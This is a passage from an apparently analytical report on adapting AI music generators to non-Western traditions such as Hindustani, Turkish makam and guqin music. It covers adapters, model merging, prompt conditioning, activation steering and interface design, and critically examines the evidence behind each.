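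The ratings are also uncertain. Each tradition had 135 matches but only 99 different pairs, because both listeners judged 36 of the pairs and each judgment counted as a match. If the team divided the pairs evenly, listeners compared the original and adapted versions of Mustango 39 times on Hindustani prompts, which gives the 68% win rate a 95% confidence interval of roughly 52% to 80%. On the blended prompts they would have compared them only 13 times. The interval for the 34% win rate is then about 15% to 61%, so the drop on blends could be due to chance.

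MusicGen's gain on makam is weaker still. A win between equally rated models opens a 15-point gap, so about four wins in a row would produce MusicGen's 58-point lead. When the team rated the three kinds of prompt separately, the adapted MusicGen gained 18 and 17 points on two and lost 79 on the third. Mehta and colleagues conclude that their method did not help with makam.

### What went wrong with makam

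Mustango's decline on makam is more convincing than the other results because its rating fell on every criterion and for every kind of prompt. After the first phase, the researchers stopped comparing the original and adapted versions directly because they considered the original clearly better. Much of the final gap between the two ratings therefore comes from each version's matches against MusicGen.

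The choice of listeners may have contributed. Three were from India and one was from Uzbekistan; none was from Turkey, and none was a professional musician. Listeners unfamiliar with a makam's intervals may prefer a smoother clip to a more accurate one. The two makam listeners agreed fairly well on rhythm, scoring 0.58 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.19 for the Hindustani pair, but they may have agreed because both preferred clean sound.

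Confused labels are another possible cause. Two of the three makam prompts printed in the paper confuse modes with rhythms. The third correctly pairs the makam Acem with the rhythm fahte, so the team can't have swapped the two labels throughout. Even if the training captions contained similar errors, these are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Mustango's instrument rating also fell, from 1531 to 1377, and confusing modes with rhythms doesn't change the instrument names. The errors also affect the listening test, because a listener can't sensibly judge which clip better captures an "Aksak makam" when aksak is a rhythm.

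A third possibility is that the adapter learned the overall sound of the archive, including its typical instruments and recording quality, without learning to produce a coherent melody. This would explain why FAD conflicted with the listeners' judgments, since the embeddings would move closer to those of real makam recordings while the music got worse. To check, researchers could retrain the adapter with corrected captions and ask Turkish musicians to identify the makam in longer clips.

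MusicGen's FAD barely changed in either tradition, so its adapter may have had little effect on the sound. The team's use of a squared-error loss may have weakened the adapter's training, since MusicGen normally learns by assigning probabilities to audio codes.

### More recordings and larger adapters

In their follow-up study on adapter design, Mehta and colleagues trained on about 209 hours of Hindustani music and 157 hours of makam. That is an average of about one hour per raga and 1.6 hours per makam, and the Hindustani captions now included the tala. They compared adapters with 2 million to 70 million weights and three internal designs:

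- Linear adapters compress and expand the numbers as described above. The team used them only with MusicGen.
- Convolution adapters combine each moment with its neighbours, which should help with short ornaments such as a murki.
- Attention adapters can relate any two moments in a clip, which should help with phrases that return much later.

The position of the adapters could determine whether the model worked. With adapters in its middle layers, MusicGen often produced loud beeps or static, even for prompts that the original model handled well. With adapters in the final layers, its music stayed coherent. Mustango produced nearly random noise when the adapters followed individual transformer layers, but it worked when they followed complete blocks of layers. Mehta and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the middle layers encode basics such as timbre and rhythm and that there was too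 little music to retrain them.

Adapters with 40 million weights usually had the best FAD, though Mustango often did about as well with 20 million. Smaller ones apparently couldn't learn enough, and those with 70 million may have overfitted. At 40 million, the best MusicGen adapters scored 10.0 on Hindustani music and 13.0 on makam, while Mustango's convolution adapters scored 6.4 and 8.4. In the first study, Mustango scored 5.18 and 2.57 with much smaller adapters and less data. The test recordings differ, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but they provide no evidence that the extra data and capacity helped Mustango.

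The team also ran a knockout tournament between five adapters of 40 million weights, with ten prompts per match. One music expert and one keen listener judged both traditions. MusicGen with a convolution adapter won for Hindustani music, and MusicGen with an attention adapter won for makam. The listeners said the attention adapter produced repetitive Hindustani music but preserved the longer structure of makam. These results fit the expected strengths of the two designs, but a knockout produces a winner even if all the competitors are equally good. The unadapted models did not take part, so the tournament can't show whether adaptation improved the music.

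In the follow-up, FAD and human judgment conflicted again. On Hindustani music, Mustango had better FAD scores, but the listeners preferred MusicGen because Mustango's pitch and rhythm were unstable. MusicGen's output was clearer but more repetitive, with a narrow range of instruments, rhythms and melodies. A listener comparing two clips at a time may not notice how narrow the range is. A user who asks for Hindustani music every day would keep hearing the same kind of piece, which is one way a model stereotypes a tradition.

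### An adapter for the guqin

The most detailed recent case concerns the guqin, a fretless Chinese zither with seven strings. *Adapting a Latent Audio Diffusion Model to Historical Guqin Recordings* (Cai, 2026) describes an adapter for Stable Audio 3 Medium trained on 42.5 hours of solo performances by 61 musicians. The adapter used DoRA, a variant of LoRA that also learns a separate scale for each row of a weight matrix. It had 21.6 million weights and took 13 hours to train on a single consumer graphics card.

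One professional listener with long experience of the guqin repertoire guided the work through seven blind listening studies. On a scale from 1 to 5, the final adapter averaged 3.88 for continuing the openings of eight unfamiliar pieces, compared with 3.38 for the best earlier version. It averaged 4.60 for five pieces generated from descriptions of scenes. None of the differences between versions was statistically significant. When the listener unknowingly rated 15 clips a second time, the scores changed by an average of 0.8 points, more than the final adapter's 0.5-point lead. The studies don't appear to include Stable Audio 3 without an adapter, so it is unknown how much the adapter improved the model.

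Cai also trained a different model from scratch on guqin recordings from the same collection. All 11 of its clips received the lowest score, and the listener could hear no guqin timbre in them. The audio decoder reproduced real guqin recordings well, so it did not cause the failure. An early adapter averaged 2.0 on the same openings. The two models differ in size and design as well as earlier training, but the result suggests that a general model is a useful starting point even when most of its training music came from elsewhere.

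Some traces of other music remained. The listener said that one clip sounded like "a cowboy guitar" and complained of semitones that sounded like a beginner practising. Guqin players use semitones outside the main five-note scale but usually reach them during a slide. The adapted models too often placed them at the moment of plucking. A program that only checks which notes are present could accept such a clip, just as it could accept a piano playing the notes of Bhairavi.

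Adding mood tags to the training captions raised the average score from 2.0 to 3.8 for pieces the model generated without a recording to continue, though this average covers only five clips. The tags made no difference when the model continued a recording, because the opening already set the key and texture.

Other adaptations have even less evidence to support them. Gong and colleagues trained a LoRA module for the first version of ACE-Step on rap and hip-hop, with an emphasis on Chinese music. They report that the adapted model pronounces Chinese more clearly and follows the genre's conventions more closely, and they present the module as a proof of concept.

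### Forgetting

Forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities after further training. With a removable adapter, the loss isn't permanent because the original weights remain intact. But while the adapter is on, it affects every prompt, including requests for pop. A service could switch it on only when a prompt names the tradition, which would leave all other requests unaffected. Blends, such as a raga over a dance beat, would still be a problem because they need both the new and the old abilities.

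Mustango's lower rating on blended prompts, which Mehta and colleagues attribute to a loss of earlier knowledge, is the closest thing to a test of forgetting in these experiments. It is indirect, because a model could still generate good dance music but be unable to combine it with a raga. A direct test would use the same pop prompts with the adapter on and off, and ask listeners to compare the results. No one seems to have published such a test for a generator adapted to a tradition. *When the Same Musical Knowledge Forgets Differently* (2026) similarly states that no earlier work had studied whether models that answer questions about audio retain musical knowledge when adapted.

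Weakening the adapter might reduce forgetting. A developer can multiply its contribution by a number below 1, which moves the model part of the way back towards its original behaviour. Cai tried a strength of 0.7 and found almost no change in the guqin ratings (3.60, against 3.56 at full strength). Cai tested only guqin music, so it is unclear whether the weaker setting preserved more of the other styles.

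*Exploring LLMs for South Asian Music Understanding and Generation* compared 33 language models on three tasks about South Asian music. The only one fine-tuned specifically for music came last on all three, with scores of 12.3%, 11.9% and 1.9%. It sometimes repeated the question or gave meaningless answers in Bengali. General music training clearly didn't teach it this tradition, but without scores from before the fine-tuning, it is unclear whether that training caused these failures.

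### Combining several traditions

Training one model on several traditions avoids maintaining separate modules. The best evidence that this can work with little forgetting comes from *CultureMERT*, in which Kanatas, Papaioannou and Potamianos trained a recognition model further on 650 hours of music: 200 hours each of Turkish makam, Hindustani and Carnatic music, and 50 hours of Greek folk music.

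In a preliminary comparison, continuing to train all the weights at once raised the model's tagging score on makam only from 83.2 to 83.8 and lowered its score on a Western collection from 89.6 to 86.0. The researchers then split the training into two stages. In the first, they adjusted only the parts of the network that process the raw sound and represent audio codes, and mixed in 20% mostly Western music to limit forgetting. In the second, they trained the whole network on all 650 hours.

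They also tested merging. After training a separate model on each tradition, they subtracted the original weights from the new ones to find what had changed. They then added a fraction *λ* of all four changes to the original model:

merged weights = original weights + *λ* × (sum of the four changes)

The best value of *λ* was 0.2. Adding the changes in full (*λ* = 1) gave poor results on every collection. The table gives the tagging scores, where random guessing would score 50. The second row shows each single-tradition model's score on its own tradition and the range of these models' scores on Western music.

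| Model | Makam | Hindustani | Carnatic | Greek | Western |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 82.4 | 74.9 | 85.7 | 89.6 |
| Trained on one tradition | 88.7 | 87.4 | 78.8 | 85.0 | 88.9–89.2 |
| Trained on all four | 89.6 | 88.2 | 79.2 | 86.9 | 89.4 |
| Merged | 89.0 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 87.3 | 89.6 |

The merged model kept its full score on Western music and did at least as well as each specialist model in that model's own tradition. The small Greek collection benefited most from being combined with others. Training on its 50 hours alone slightly lowered the score, while both combined models raised it. A tradition with few recordings may therefore do better in a shared model than in one of its own.

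This approach may work less well for generators than for recognition models, which only have to tell ragas and makams apart. Averaging the changes in a generator might blend the two into one vaguely modal style. Researchers could test this cheaply by merging LoRA modules for two traditions and asking musicians to identify the mode in the output.

Separate training also makes it easier for a community to withdraw consent. If a community withdraws its recordings, the developer can delete that community's module or, if the modules have been merged, merge them again without it. Either step removes the recordings' influence without retraining the large model, provided that the original model was never trained on them. A model trained jointly on all the traditions doesn't allow this. Even with separate modules, the developer can't recall copies that other people have already downloaded.

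### The cost of each tradition

The computing cost is low. In the follow-up by Mehta and colleagues, the preferred MusicGen adapters took 20 and 22 GPU hours to train, and the best Mustango adapters took about 45. At a rental price of one dollar per GPU hour, that is 20 to 45 dollars per tradition. These figures cover one successful run each, and a developer who repeated the search over designs, sizes and positions would pay many times more. Paying a musician 30 dollars an hour to listen once to all 209 hours of Hindustani music and check the labels would cost about 6,300 dollars.

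Adapters for 100 traditions would need up to 4,500 GPU hours and 8 gigabytes of storage, which a commercial company could easily afford. Getting recordings, permissions and qualified listeners for each tradition would be much harder. The two experiments suggest that success with one tradition does not reliably predict success with another, so a developer would need to test every adapter with listeners qualified in its tradition.

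Copyright can keep a finished adapter out of use. Cai found less than an hour of openly licensed guqin music and relied on a private collection of recordings still under copyright. The code is public, but Cai has not released the adapter or the music it generated, so musicians can't use the adapter and other researchers can't check the ratings against the audio.

Adapters also usually have to be retrained when the base model is replaced, because their weights adjust the internal numbers of one particular model. ElevenLabs sells fine-tuned versions of its music generator, and its guide *Music Finetunes* says that those made for version 1 don't work with version 2. A community with a good collection of recordings could train a new adapter, but it would need to repeat the listening tests and retain the right to use the recordings.

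### Who can adapt a model

Musicians can train an adapter themselves only if they have access to the model's weights, which commercial services such as Suno keep private. *MusGU+* (Ibáñez-Martínez, Serra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten systems and concluded that only three realistically suit individual musicians who want to train on their own music: RAVE, DDSP-VST and Neutone Morpho. MusicGen and YuE can be adapted in principle, but this takes technical skill, powerful hardware and more data than most musicians have. The review relied on documentation and did not observe musicians trying to train the systems.

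Its finding that Suno offered no practical way to adapt a model drew on material from February 2026 and is out of date. Suno added custom models on March 26 (Suno, *Introducing v5.5*, 2026). Subscribers can train up to three, each on as few as six songs, according to Suno's *Custom Models in v5.5*. They must own the rights to the songs, and they can't share the model with other users. An ensemble could train a model for its own work, but it couldn't offer an improved Hindustani model to everyone who asks Suno for Indian music.

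ElevenLabs accepts at most 250 minutes of audio per fine-tuned model, about a fifth of the Hindustani music in the first adapter study and 2% of the amount in the second. Most users may upload only original compositions that they own outright; performing on a recording or licensing it is not enough. Qualifying business customers can use catalogues they fully own. These rules protect rights holders but poorly suit a tradition whose repertoire belongs to no single musician.

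ElevenLabs also provides ready-made modules. *Introducing Music Finetunes in ElevenCreative* lists 11, including Arabic Groove, 70s Cambodian Rock, Afro House and Wooden Slit Drum. The modules make specific regional styles available to people who have no recordings of their own, but the company gives no test results for them. Users also can't tell from a label as broad as "Arabic Groove" which of the many Arab traditions the module has learned.

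Open models leave musicians with more control. ACE-Step 1.5 runs on a computer with less than 4 gigabytes of graphics memory, and Gong and colleagues say users can train a LoRA module on a few songs to capture their own style. A few songs could teach a model the sound of a sarangi player's instrument, but they are unlikely to cover even one raga well, let alone the 200 in the larger Hindustani collection.

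## Conditioning generation on genre, mode or region

Conditioning steers a generator with an extra input, without changing its weights. A user can type "raga Bhairavi", play a melody or supply a recording, and each makes some outputs more likely. A text tag needs no new recordings or further training, but it can only draw on what the model learned in training. In *Bias beyond Borders*, commercial generators received a style description for every artist, yet their output was further from the real music for lower-resource regions and genres than for higher-resource ones.

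### How a condition reaches the music

Huang and colleagues' Google system and MusicGen both use cross-attention to condition music on a text prompt. For each moment of the music, the network compares its current list of numbers with the embedding of each piece of the prompt, gives each piece a weight, and adds the weighted average to the list. The weights can change from moment to moment, so the word "tabla" might count for more where the drums enter.

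A melody carries the notes of Bhairavi even if the model has never learned the word. The melody version of MusicGen places the reference tune before the sequence of audio codes, so the network can use it throughout generation. A recording also contains the tuning, the ornaments and the sound of the instrument. A sarangi player can therefore make up for a word the model hasn't learned by playing a few phrases and letting the model continue. In Cai's guqin experiments, mood tags made no difference once the model had a real opening to continue. However, the output may stay close to the recording supplied, and the user needs the right to use that recording.

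A fourth method, activation steering, bypasses the inputs and changes the numbers inside the network while it generates.

### Guidance and the loss of variety

Classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the effect of a prompt, needs a network that can make one prediction with the prompt (*c*) and another without it (*u*). Developers train the network to do both by hiding the prompt for some of the examples, 10% in Huang and colleagues' system. The guided prediction is *u* + *w*(*c* − *u*), where *w* is the guidance strength, so *w* = 1 gives *c*. Making both predictions roughly doubles the computation.

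MusicGen's predictions are logarithms of probabilities, so for such a model the formula amounts to

guided probability ∝ *p* × (*q*/*p*)<sup>*w*</sup>

where *p* is the probability of a continuation without the prompt and *q* its probability with the prompt. The ratio *q*/*p* is large for sounds that are common under the tag and rare elsewhere, and guidance raises that ratio to a power.

Suppose a model given the tag "Hindustani music" leads with a voice in 60% of its clips and with a sitar in 40%. Without any tag, it leads with a voice in 30% and a sitar in 2%. The ratio of the tagged share to the untagged share is 2 for the voice and 20 for the sitar, so the formula raises the share of sitar clips from 40% at *w* = 1 to 87% at *w* = 2 and 98.5% at *w* = 3. Real guidance works on one audio code or one denoising step at a time, so its effect on whole instruments would follow the formula less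 exactly.

Guidance therefore reduces variety by favouring whatever distinguishes a tradition from the rest of the training data, which may not be what is most common or most valued within the tradition. Singing is central to Hindustani music but also common in pop, so strong guidance could favour the sitar over singing. A model could produce stereotypes this way even if its training recordings were perfectly balanced.

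Huang and colleagues tried conditioning strengths from 1 to 15 and found that the quality of the music fell above an optimum. They measured the Fréchet Audio Distance and how well the audio matched the text, but not how similar the clips were to each other. A developer could measure the loss of variety by generating 100 clips from one tag at several strengths, counting the different lead instruments and asking musicians to identify the ragas.

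### Bare tags and structured tags

The tag "Indian music" doesn't specify a raga, tala or instruments, so the model falls back on its defaults. For their larger adapter study, Mehta and colleagues wrote captions that specify all three, such as "Hindustani Classical with Tanpura, Tabla, Voice, Harmonium in Bhairavi raga in Teental". They put the archive's metadata into five differently worded templates so that the model wouldn't depend on one phrasing. By contrast, the caption they quote from MusicGen's original training describes an 80s pop track with drums and synth.

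A structured tag requires the model to combine musical features it has learned separately. The Hindustani collection has 200 ragas and 26 talas, which make 5,200 possible pairs. The 209 hours of training music make about 25,000 clips of 30 seconds, or fewer than five per pair, and real recordings are spread much less evenly. For most pairs, the model must have learned the raga from some recordings and the tala from others. Mehta and colleagues didn't compare structured captions with bare ones, so they didn't measure how much the extra detail helps.

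Park and Arthur (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *From Prompting to Describing*. They asked listeners to describe clips generated from 200 English prompts that people had written for the commercial generator Udio, then compared the 50 prompts that best matched the English speakers' descriptions with the 50 that matched worst. Instruments appeared in 70% of the best-matched prompts and 18% of the worst, and music theory terms appeared in 48% and 26%. Genre words made up nearly the same share of the text in both groups (37% and 36%), so the better matches didn't come from more genre labelling. Stories and scenes made up 17% of the text in the best-matched prompts and 45% in the worst.

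These results only weakly favour structured tags. Listeners naturally mention instruments, so a prompt that lists them will match their descriptions more closely even if the music is no better. Park and Arthur also chose Udio because Suno rewrites prompts extensively, so a structured tag may not reach Suno's music model intact.

### Prompts in other languages

MusicGen's text encoder, T5, handles most of the world's languages poorly. Google built T5's vocabulary from English, German, French and Romanian text, so it has no tokens for Bengali or Devanagari letters. A prompt in either script reaches the generator as little more than unknown-text markers. A Hindi speaker has to type "Bhairavi" in Latin letters, and the result may depend on whether the training captions used the same spelling.

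Replacing T5 with a multilingual encoder may create a different problem. *SoS* (2026) tested seven image generators with prompts about 171 cultural identities, translated into 14 languages. In at least two languages, six of the seven generators responded strongly to the language of the prompt at the expense of its meaning. The effect grew stronger in the upper layers of the text encoders. A music model with the same problem might add a sitar to a string quartet because the request was in Hindi.

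There seems to be no comparable test of a music generator. Spanio and colleagues had listeners in three countries but used only English prompts, and Gong and colleagues tested ACE-Step 1.5 only on Chinese and English prompts. A direct test would translate the same 50 requests into several languages, generate the music with the same random seeds, and ask listeners who can't see the prompts whether the style has changed. Half of the requests should be for music unrelated to the language of the prompt, to distinguish understanding the request from associating its language with a style.

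Translation alone may not be enough, because people from different countries may ask for music in different ways. Park and Arthur also collected descriptions of the Udio clips from 78 Korean speakers and compared them with descriptions from 70 English speakers. Korean speakers used more of their words to describe mood (16.6%, against 13.1%) and fewer to describe genre (11.8%, against 15.2%). If they write prompts the same way, a model trained mainly on genre tags will serve them less well. But the groups differed in more than language, since the English speakers were students at one American university and the Korean speakers were volunteers and paid participants recruited online.

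### Intervals between the notes of MIDI

MIDI stores a melody as numbered notes. By default, neighbouring notes are a semitone (100 cents) apart, with twelve semitones to the octave. Standard Turkish theory divides the octave into 53 commas of about 22.6 cents each. The makam Hicaz begins with steps of 5, 12 and 5 commas, which put its second, third and fourth notes at 113, 385 and 498 cents above the first. The nearest MIDI notes are at 100, 400 and 500 cents. Rounding to these notes widens the middle step from 272 to 300 cents, an error of more than a quarter of a semitone. Performers also adjust these intervals, so the theoretical figures are approximate.

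MIDI offers several workarounds:

- A pitch-bend message shifts the notes by a fraction of a semitone. On the usual setting, it covers 200 cents in each direction with 16,384 positions. Moving the bend about 620 positions below the centre lowers the third note of Hicaz from 400 to 385 cents.
- Since a bend affects every note on its channel, simultaneous notes may need different channels. An extension called MIDI Polyphonic Expression handles this by giving each note its own.
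- The MIDI Tuning Standard redefines the pitch of each numbered note. This suits the fixed intervals of a retuned scale better than glides.

A generator learns from these workarounds only if its training files contain them. Earlier Hindustani generators learned from textbook notation or from MIDI extracted from recordings, and both lost the ornaments and the movement between notes, according to *Hierarchical Generative Modeling of Melodic Vocal Contours in Hindustani Classical Music* (Shikarpur, Dendukuri and colleagues, 2024).

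### Language models and Bengali songs

Language models usually write music in a text format such as ABC notation, which represents notes by letters. ABC can approximate a glide with grace notes and ties, but it can't represent a continuous slide or a microtone. *Exploring LLMs for South Asian Music Understanding and Generation* is the most detailed test of how well language models handle a non-Western tradition in this format.

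Kader and colleagues first gave 33 models 504 multiple-choice questions: 163 on music theory, 143 on general knowledge of the tradition and 198 on choosing how a song continues. They asked the theory and knowledge questions in Bengali. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 90.8% of the theory questions, 89.4% of the knowledge questions and 85.2% of the continuation questions. Most open models scored between 23% and 40% on theory, where guessing would give 25%.

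Next, the nine models that did best and wrote usable notation composed melodies for 100 Bengali lyrics, half from Rabindra Sangeet (the songs of Rabindranath Tagore) and half from Nazrul Sangeet (the songs of Kazi Nazrul Islam). The prompts had five levels of detail, which progressively added information such as scale, rhythm, genre and style. Three annotators with formal training judged 20 melodies from each model, all from third-level prompts.

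| Model | Recognisably South Asian classical | Correct style (Rabindra or Nazrul) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 40% |
| Cogito 8B | 65% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55% | 40% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0% | 0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40% is eight melodies out of 20, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 61%, but the gap between 95% and 40% is still large. The tag produced the broad tradition but not the specific style, despite the model's strong knowledge of theory. ABC notation may be partly responsible, because it leaves out ornaments that help listeners recognise a style. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

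Further detail in the prompt barely improved the automatic scores, which were about as good at the second and third levels as at the fourth and fifth. But those scores are a poor guide to style, since models that followed the requested scale in 99% to 100% of cases had style scores as low as 0%. The annotators didn't compare levels, so there may have been an improvement that the automatic scores missed.

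### GaMaDHaNi, a model built around Hindustani singing

A model designed for one tradition can avoid Western notation. Shikarpur and colleagues' GaMaDHaNi represents a singer's melody as a pitch curve with 100 values per second, in steps of 10 cents. A murki lasting a fifth of a second gets 20 values, whereas MusicGen's melody input averages over about half a second. The 272-cent interval in Hicaz would become 270 cents if its first note fell exactly on one of the 10-cent steps.

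The system uses one network to generate the pitch curve and a second to turn the curve into the sound of a particular singer's voice. Because the first network learns only melody, it needs much less music than a general audio model. The training collection had about 120 hours of recordings by 56 singers. A separation program removed most of the accompaniment, but some sarangi and tabla remained and could be heard in the generated audio.

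Fifteen musicians trained in Hindustani or Carnatic music compared pairs of 8.2-second clips and judged which was more musically interesting. They preferred GaMaDHaNi to a model that generated audio without a pitch curve, but did not significantly prefer it to a model that used EnCodec, the compression program in MusicGen. The EnCodec model tended to hold long notes, which resembles the slow opening of a raga. Listeners can't notice in 8.2 seconds that the melody never develops, so longer clips would make the comparison fairer.

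GaMaDHaNi can also continue a four-second phrase or fill in the detail of a rough melodic outline. Given a plain descending scale, it added glides and fast oscillations typical of Hindustani singing. Across 64 test melodies, the correlation between the requested outline and the generated one was 0.97. An outline suits the tradition better than a chord chart because the user supplies the main notes and the model supplies the movement between them.

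GaMaDHaNi doesn't let users choose a raga, a tala or even the tonic, the home note to which the other notes relate. Without a tonic, a set of pitches doesn't identify a raga. In *The Moving Drone*, a live performance that used GaMaDHaNi, two of the ragas, Bhairavi and Kafi, use the same seven pitches but have different home notes. The performers described the audio as noisy and distorted. They used this for artistic effect, but a commercial service could hardly accept it. The musicians and labels behind the training recordings had given permission for research, but they may not have had generative models in mind.

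### Steering a model from the inside

Activation steering changes a model's internal numbers during generation. In the simplest version, researchers run two groups of examples through the model, one with a property and one without, and average the internal numbers for each group. The difference between the averages is a direction *v*. During generation, the program replaces the internal list *h* with

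*h* + *αv*

where *α* sets the strength. *Latent Space Disentanglement via Activation Steering for Interpretable Attribute Control* (2026) uses this method on a model that writes notes, with 1,280 examples each of long and short notes. *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026) is about the corresponding technique for diffusion models.

Joe, Harshith and colleagues (2025) steered MusicGen between rock, classical, electronic music and jazz in *Genre Controlled Music Generation via Activation Steering*. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations and used the classifier's weights as the steering direction. In a test with 24 listeners, the seven trained musicians preferred the steered blend of two genres to one made with a text prompt in 74% to 81% of comparisons, and the other 17 listeners did so in 60% to 73%. The prompts printed in the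 paper name only the target genre, which may have put prompting at a disadvantage because the task was to blend two.

The method needs little computing time or data. Collecting the internal numbers took 1.5 hours on one graphics processor, and each genre needed 900 ten-second clips, or 2.5 hours of music. The 19 hours of Hindustani music in the first adapter study would be enough for a general Hindustani direction. But its 41 ragas averaged only 28 minutes each, so a direction for a single raga, such as Bhairavi, would be less reliable.

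Steering also works much better for single notes than for modes, which depend on how notes are organised. In *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines*, Zhao, Beaglehole and colleagues (2025) learned steering directions for MusicGen from synthetic examples of Western music theory. The table shows how often a classifier detected the requested property at the strongest setting.

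| Property | Chance | Prompt only | Steering only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note | 8% | 44% | 82% | 95% |
| Interval | 8% | 10% | 22% | 25% |
| Chord type | 25% | 27% | 34% | 35% |
| Scale | 14% | 19% | 18% | 23% |

One of the seven scales, the Phrygian mode, has the same notes as the basic form of the raga Bhairavi. If steering can barely produce a requested scale, it is unlikely to produce a raga, which also needs the right phrases and ornaments. The classifier may have caused some of the failure, since Zhao and colleagues trained it on simple synthetic clips and then applied it to full music.

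Another approach is to steer a model using features it has already learned. In *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025) split MusicGen's internal activations into features that are active only for certain sounds. One responds to taiko and other low drums, and another to what an automatic labeller called Eastern European folk wind music. Steering brought the output closer to a feature's typical examples for 15% to 35% of the features tested, depending on the layer and settings. Ten listeners matched clips to the target sound for 50 of the most steerable features, and chose the steered clip in 66 of 100 trials, compared with 33 expected from guessing.

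These features show that MusicGen has learned something about certain non-Western sounds, but not that it can use them correctly. Low drums, for example, are only part of taiko music. The search also discarded any feature active in fewer than 1% of the test clips, so it could easily have missed a rare tradition.

None of these experiments asked musicians from a non-Western tradition to judge steered music, and there seems to be no published test of activation steering for cultural accuracy. The closest work, *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026), is on text. It describes a direction calculated by subtracting the average of all other cultures from the target culture. This emphasises what is distinctive about the target culture and suppresses what it shares with others, so in music it could favour the sitar over the voice for the same reason that guidance does.

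Steering can also damage the output. In *Music Circuit* (2026), two conventional steering methods often disrupted generation and produced the requested style less often than a method that changes only some of the network's components. A text prompt alone produced the requested style in 113 of 150 attempts, so steering is most useful where a model has learned a sound but not a word for it.

### Caricature, hybrid styles and Western controls

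Developers have known since the first large text-to-music models that conditioning on tags risks stereotyping. In 2023, Huang and colleagues warned that requests for cultural or religious genres could produce mock accents and parodies, such as "mock Black singing" for soulful vocals or mock Spanish for Latin music. They added that such clips may sound authentic to people outside the community, and decided not to release the model until its risks were better understood. They did not measure the stereotyping, since listeners in their test judged only which clip matched a caption better.

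The warning is plausible given how guidance is calculated. An accent is highly distinctive of a tag, so strong guidance would exaggerate it. A developer could lower the strength for cultural tags, but the model would then follow the request less closely and might drift towards pop. More specific tags are a better remedy where the training data support them, because a request for a particular singing style leaves less to the model's defaults.

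Tags also impose boundaries on music that doesn't have them. Rabindra Sangeet draws on Hindustani classical music, Bengali folk song and Western music. Tagging it as only one of these omits the other two, and giving it a separate tag doesn't capture the differences among Tagore's 2,232 songs. A tag also keeps the meaning it had when the training data were collected, even if the style has since changed. Combining several tags with adjustable weights would allow for hybrids, but musicians wouldn't necessarily combine two styles by taking a weighted average.

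Cultural tags can conflict with a model's other inputs. Mehta and colleagues suspect that the adapted Mustango's melody and rhythm were unstable because it no longer received the chords and beats it had learned to rely on. If so, a developer has to choose between Western controls that distort the music and a model that performs poorly without them. Replacing the chords with a tonic and the beats with the position in the tala (the rhythmic cycle) would avoid that choice, but the model would have to be retrained on recordings with every cycle marked, which few archives have.

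## Controls, defaults and prompt assistance

An interface determines what text and settings a model receives, so it can change the music without changing the model. If a user types "relaxing evening music", a music service may suggest tags such as "cinematic", and each tag the user clicks narrows the request. If the service ranks its suggestions by popularity, styles that are already common will probably attract even more clicks. Default settings fill in whatever the user leaves open. A language model may then expand the three words into a paragraph that names instruments and a tempo, and the music model may receive only that paragraph.

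*Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music* (Casini, Cros Vila and colleagues, 2025) examines 101,953 songs published on Suno and Udio between May and October 2024. Udio suggested popular tags, updated the list as the user typed, and turned the prompt into tags unless the user switched on Manual Mode. Suno also suggested tags but labelled its text box "Style of Music". Udio's tags were mostly short and separated by commas, while Suno's were longer and read more like descriptions. The interfaces may have caused the difference, though the two services also had different users.

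Of the 35,746 different tags in the collection, 80.7% appeared only once, so a list of popular tags would never show them. Popularity also depends on who uses a service. English accounted for 71% of lyrics on Udio and 47% on Suno, and no Indian language was among the 15 most common. (The paper's table lists 3.3% of Suno's lyrics as "Indian", but the language code beside that figure is the one for Indonesian.)

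Users also put instructions in square brackets among the lyrics. The most common were "verse", with 88,270 uses, and "chorus", with 65,342. Most of the top 25 describe the sections of a pop song, and none is "alap", the slow opening of a Hindustani performance. Udio displays a list of popular instructions when the user presses the slash key, which probably encourages users to keep choosing the same ones.

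### What Suno and Google offer at the end of 2026

Suno's *How to Use* page describes three sliders in Custom mode. Weirdness runs from Safe to Chaos, Style Influence sets how closely the music follows the style text, and Audio Influence appears when the user uploads a recording. Crosley's independent *Suno Guide*, updated for v6, also lists a Variety slider and the option to start from a MIDI file. None of the three sliders on Suno's page sets a region, a mode or a tuning. A user can type "makam Hicaz" in the style field or supply a melody, but a MIDI file would preserve the makam's intervals only if the service reads its pitch-bend messages.

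Google's guides for Lyria 3 also rely on free text. In *Ultimate prompting guide for Lyria 3 models*, Nguyen and Chinoy (2026) promise "granular control over vocals, instrumentation, and arrangement", but this list leaves out mode and tuning. Google DeepMind's *How to create effective prompts with Lyria* starts with a request for "a rock song" and then suggests uploading a picture, such as a holiday photo. A user who uploads a photograph of Jaipur names no style, so the system has to infer one from the scenery, which seems an easy way to get a stereotype.

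The nearest thing to a regional menu is the set of ready-made fine-tuned models from ElevenLabs, such as Arabic Groove and 70s Cambodian Rock.

### What the proposals assume about the model

Mehta and colleagues recommend keeping region and genre controls out of "advanced settings". This assumes that the model can already generate the music but users don't find it. Suppose 10% of users open the advanced settings, a fifth of those choose a tradition that is rare in the training data, and the model gets it right a quarter of the time. Then 0.5% of all requests produce correct music in such a tradition and 1.5% produce incorrect music. If the developer moves the control to the front page and 60% of users see it, the shares become 3% and 9%. Making the control more visible increases errors as well as correct results, so it helps most once the model is reasonably accurate.

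Their second proposal is to replace labels such as "world" with specific names, such as Gnawa, a ritual music of Morocco, or taiko, Japanese drumming. This works only if the training captions included those names. Otherwise, the user gets generic music labeled with a specific name.

The third proposal, short explanations of each style, does not depend on the model. At half an hour each and 30 dollars an hour, writing explanations of 200 ragas would cost only 3,000 dollars. But an accurate explanation next to an inaccurate clip could make the clip more convincing, especially to students.

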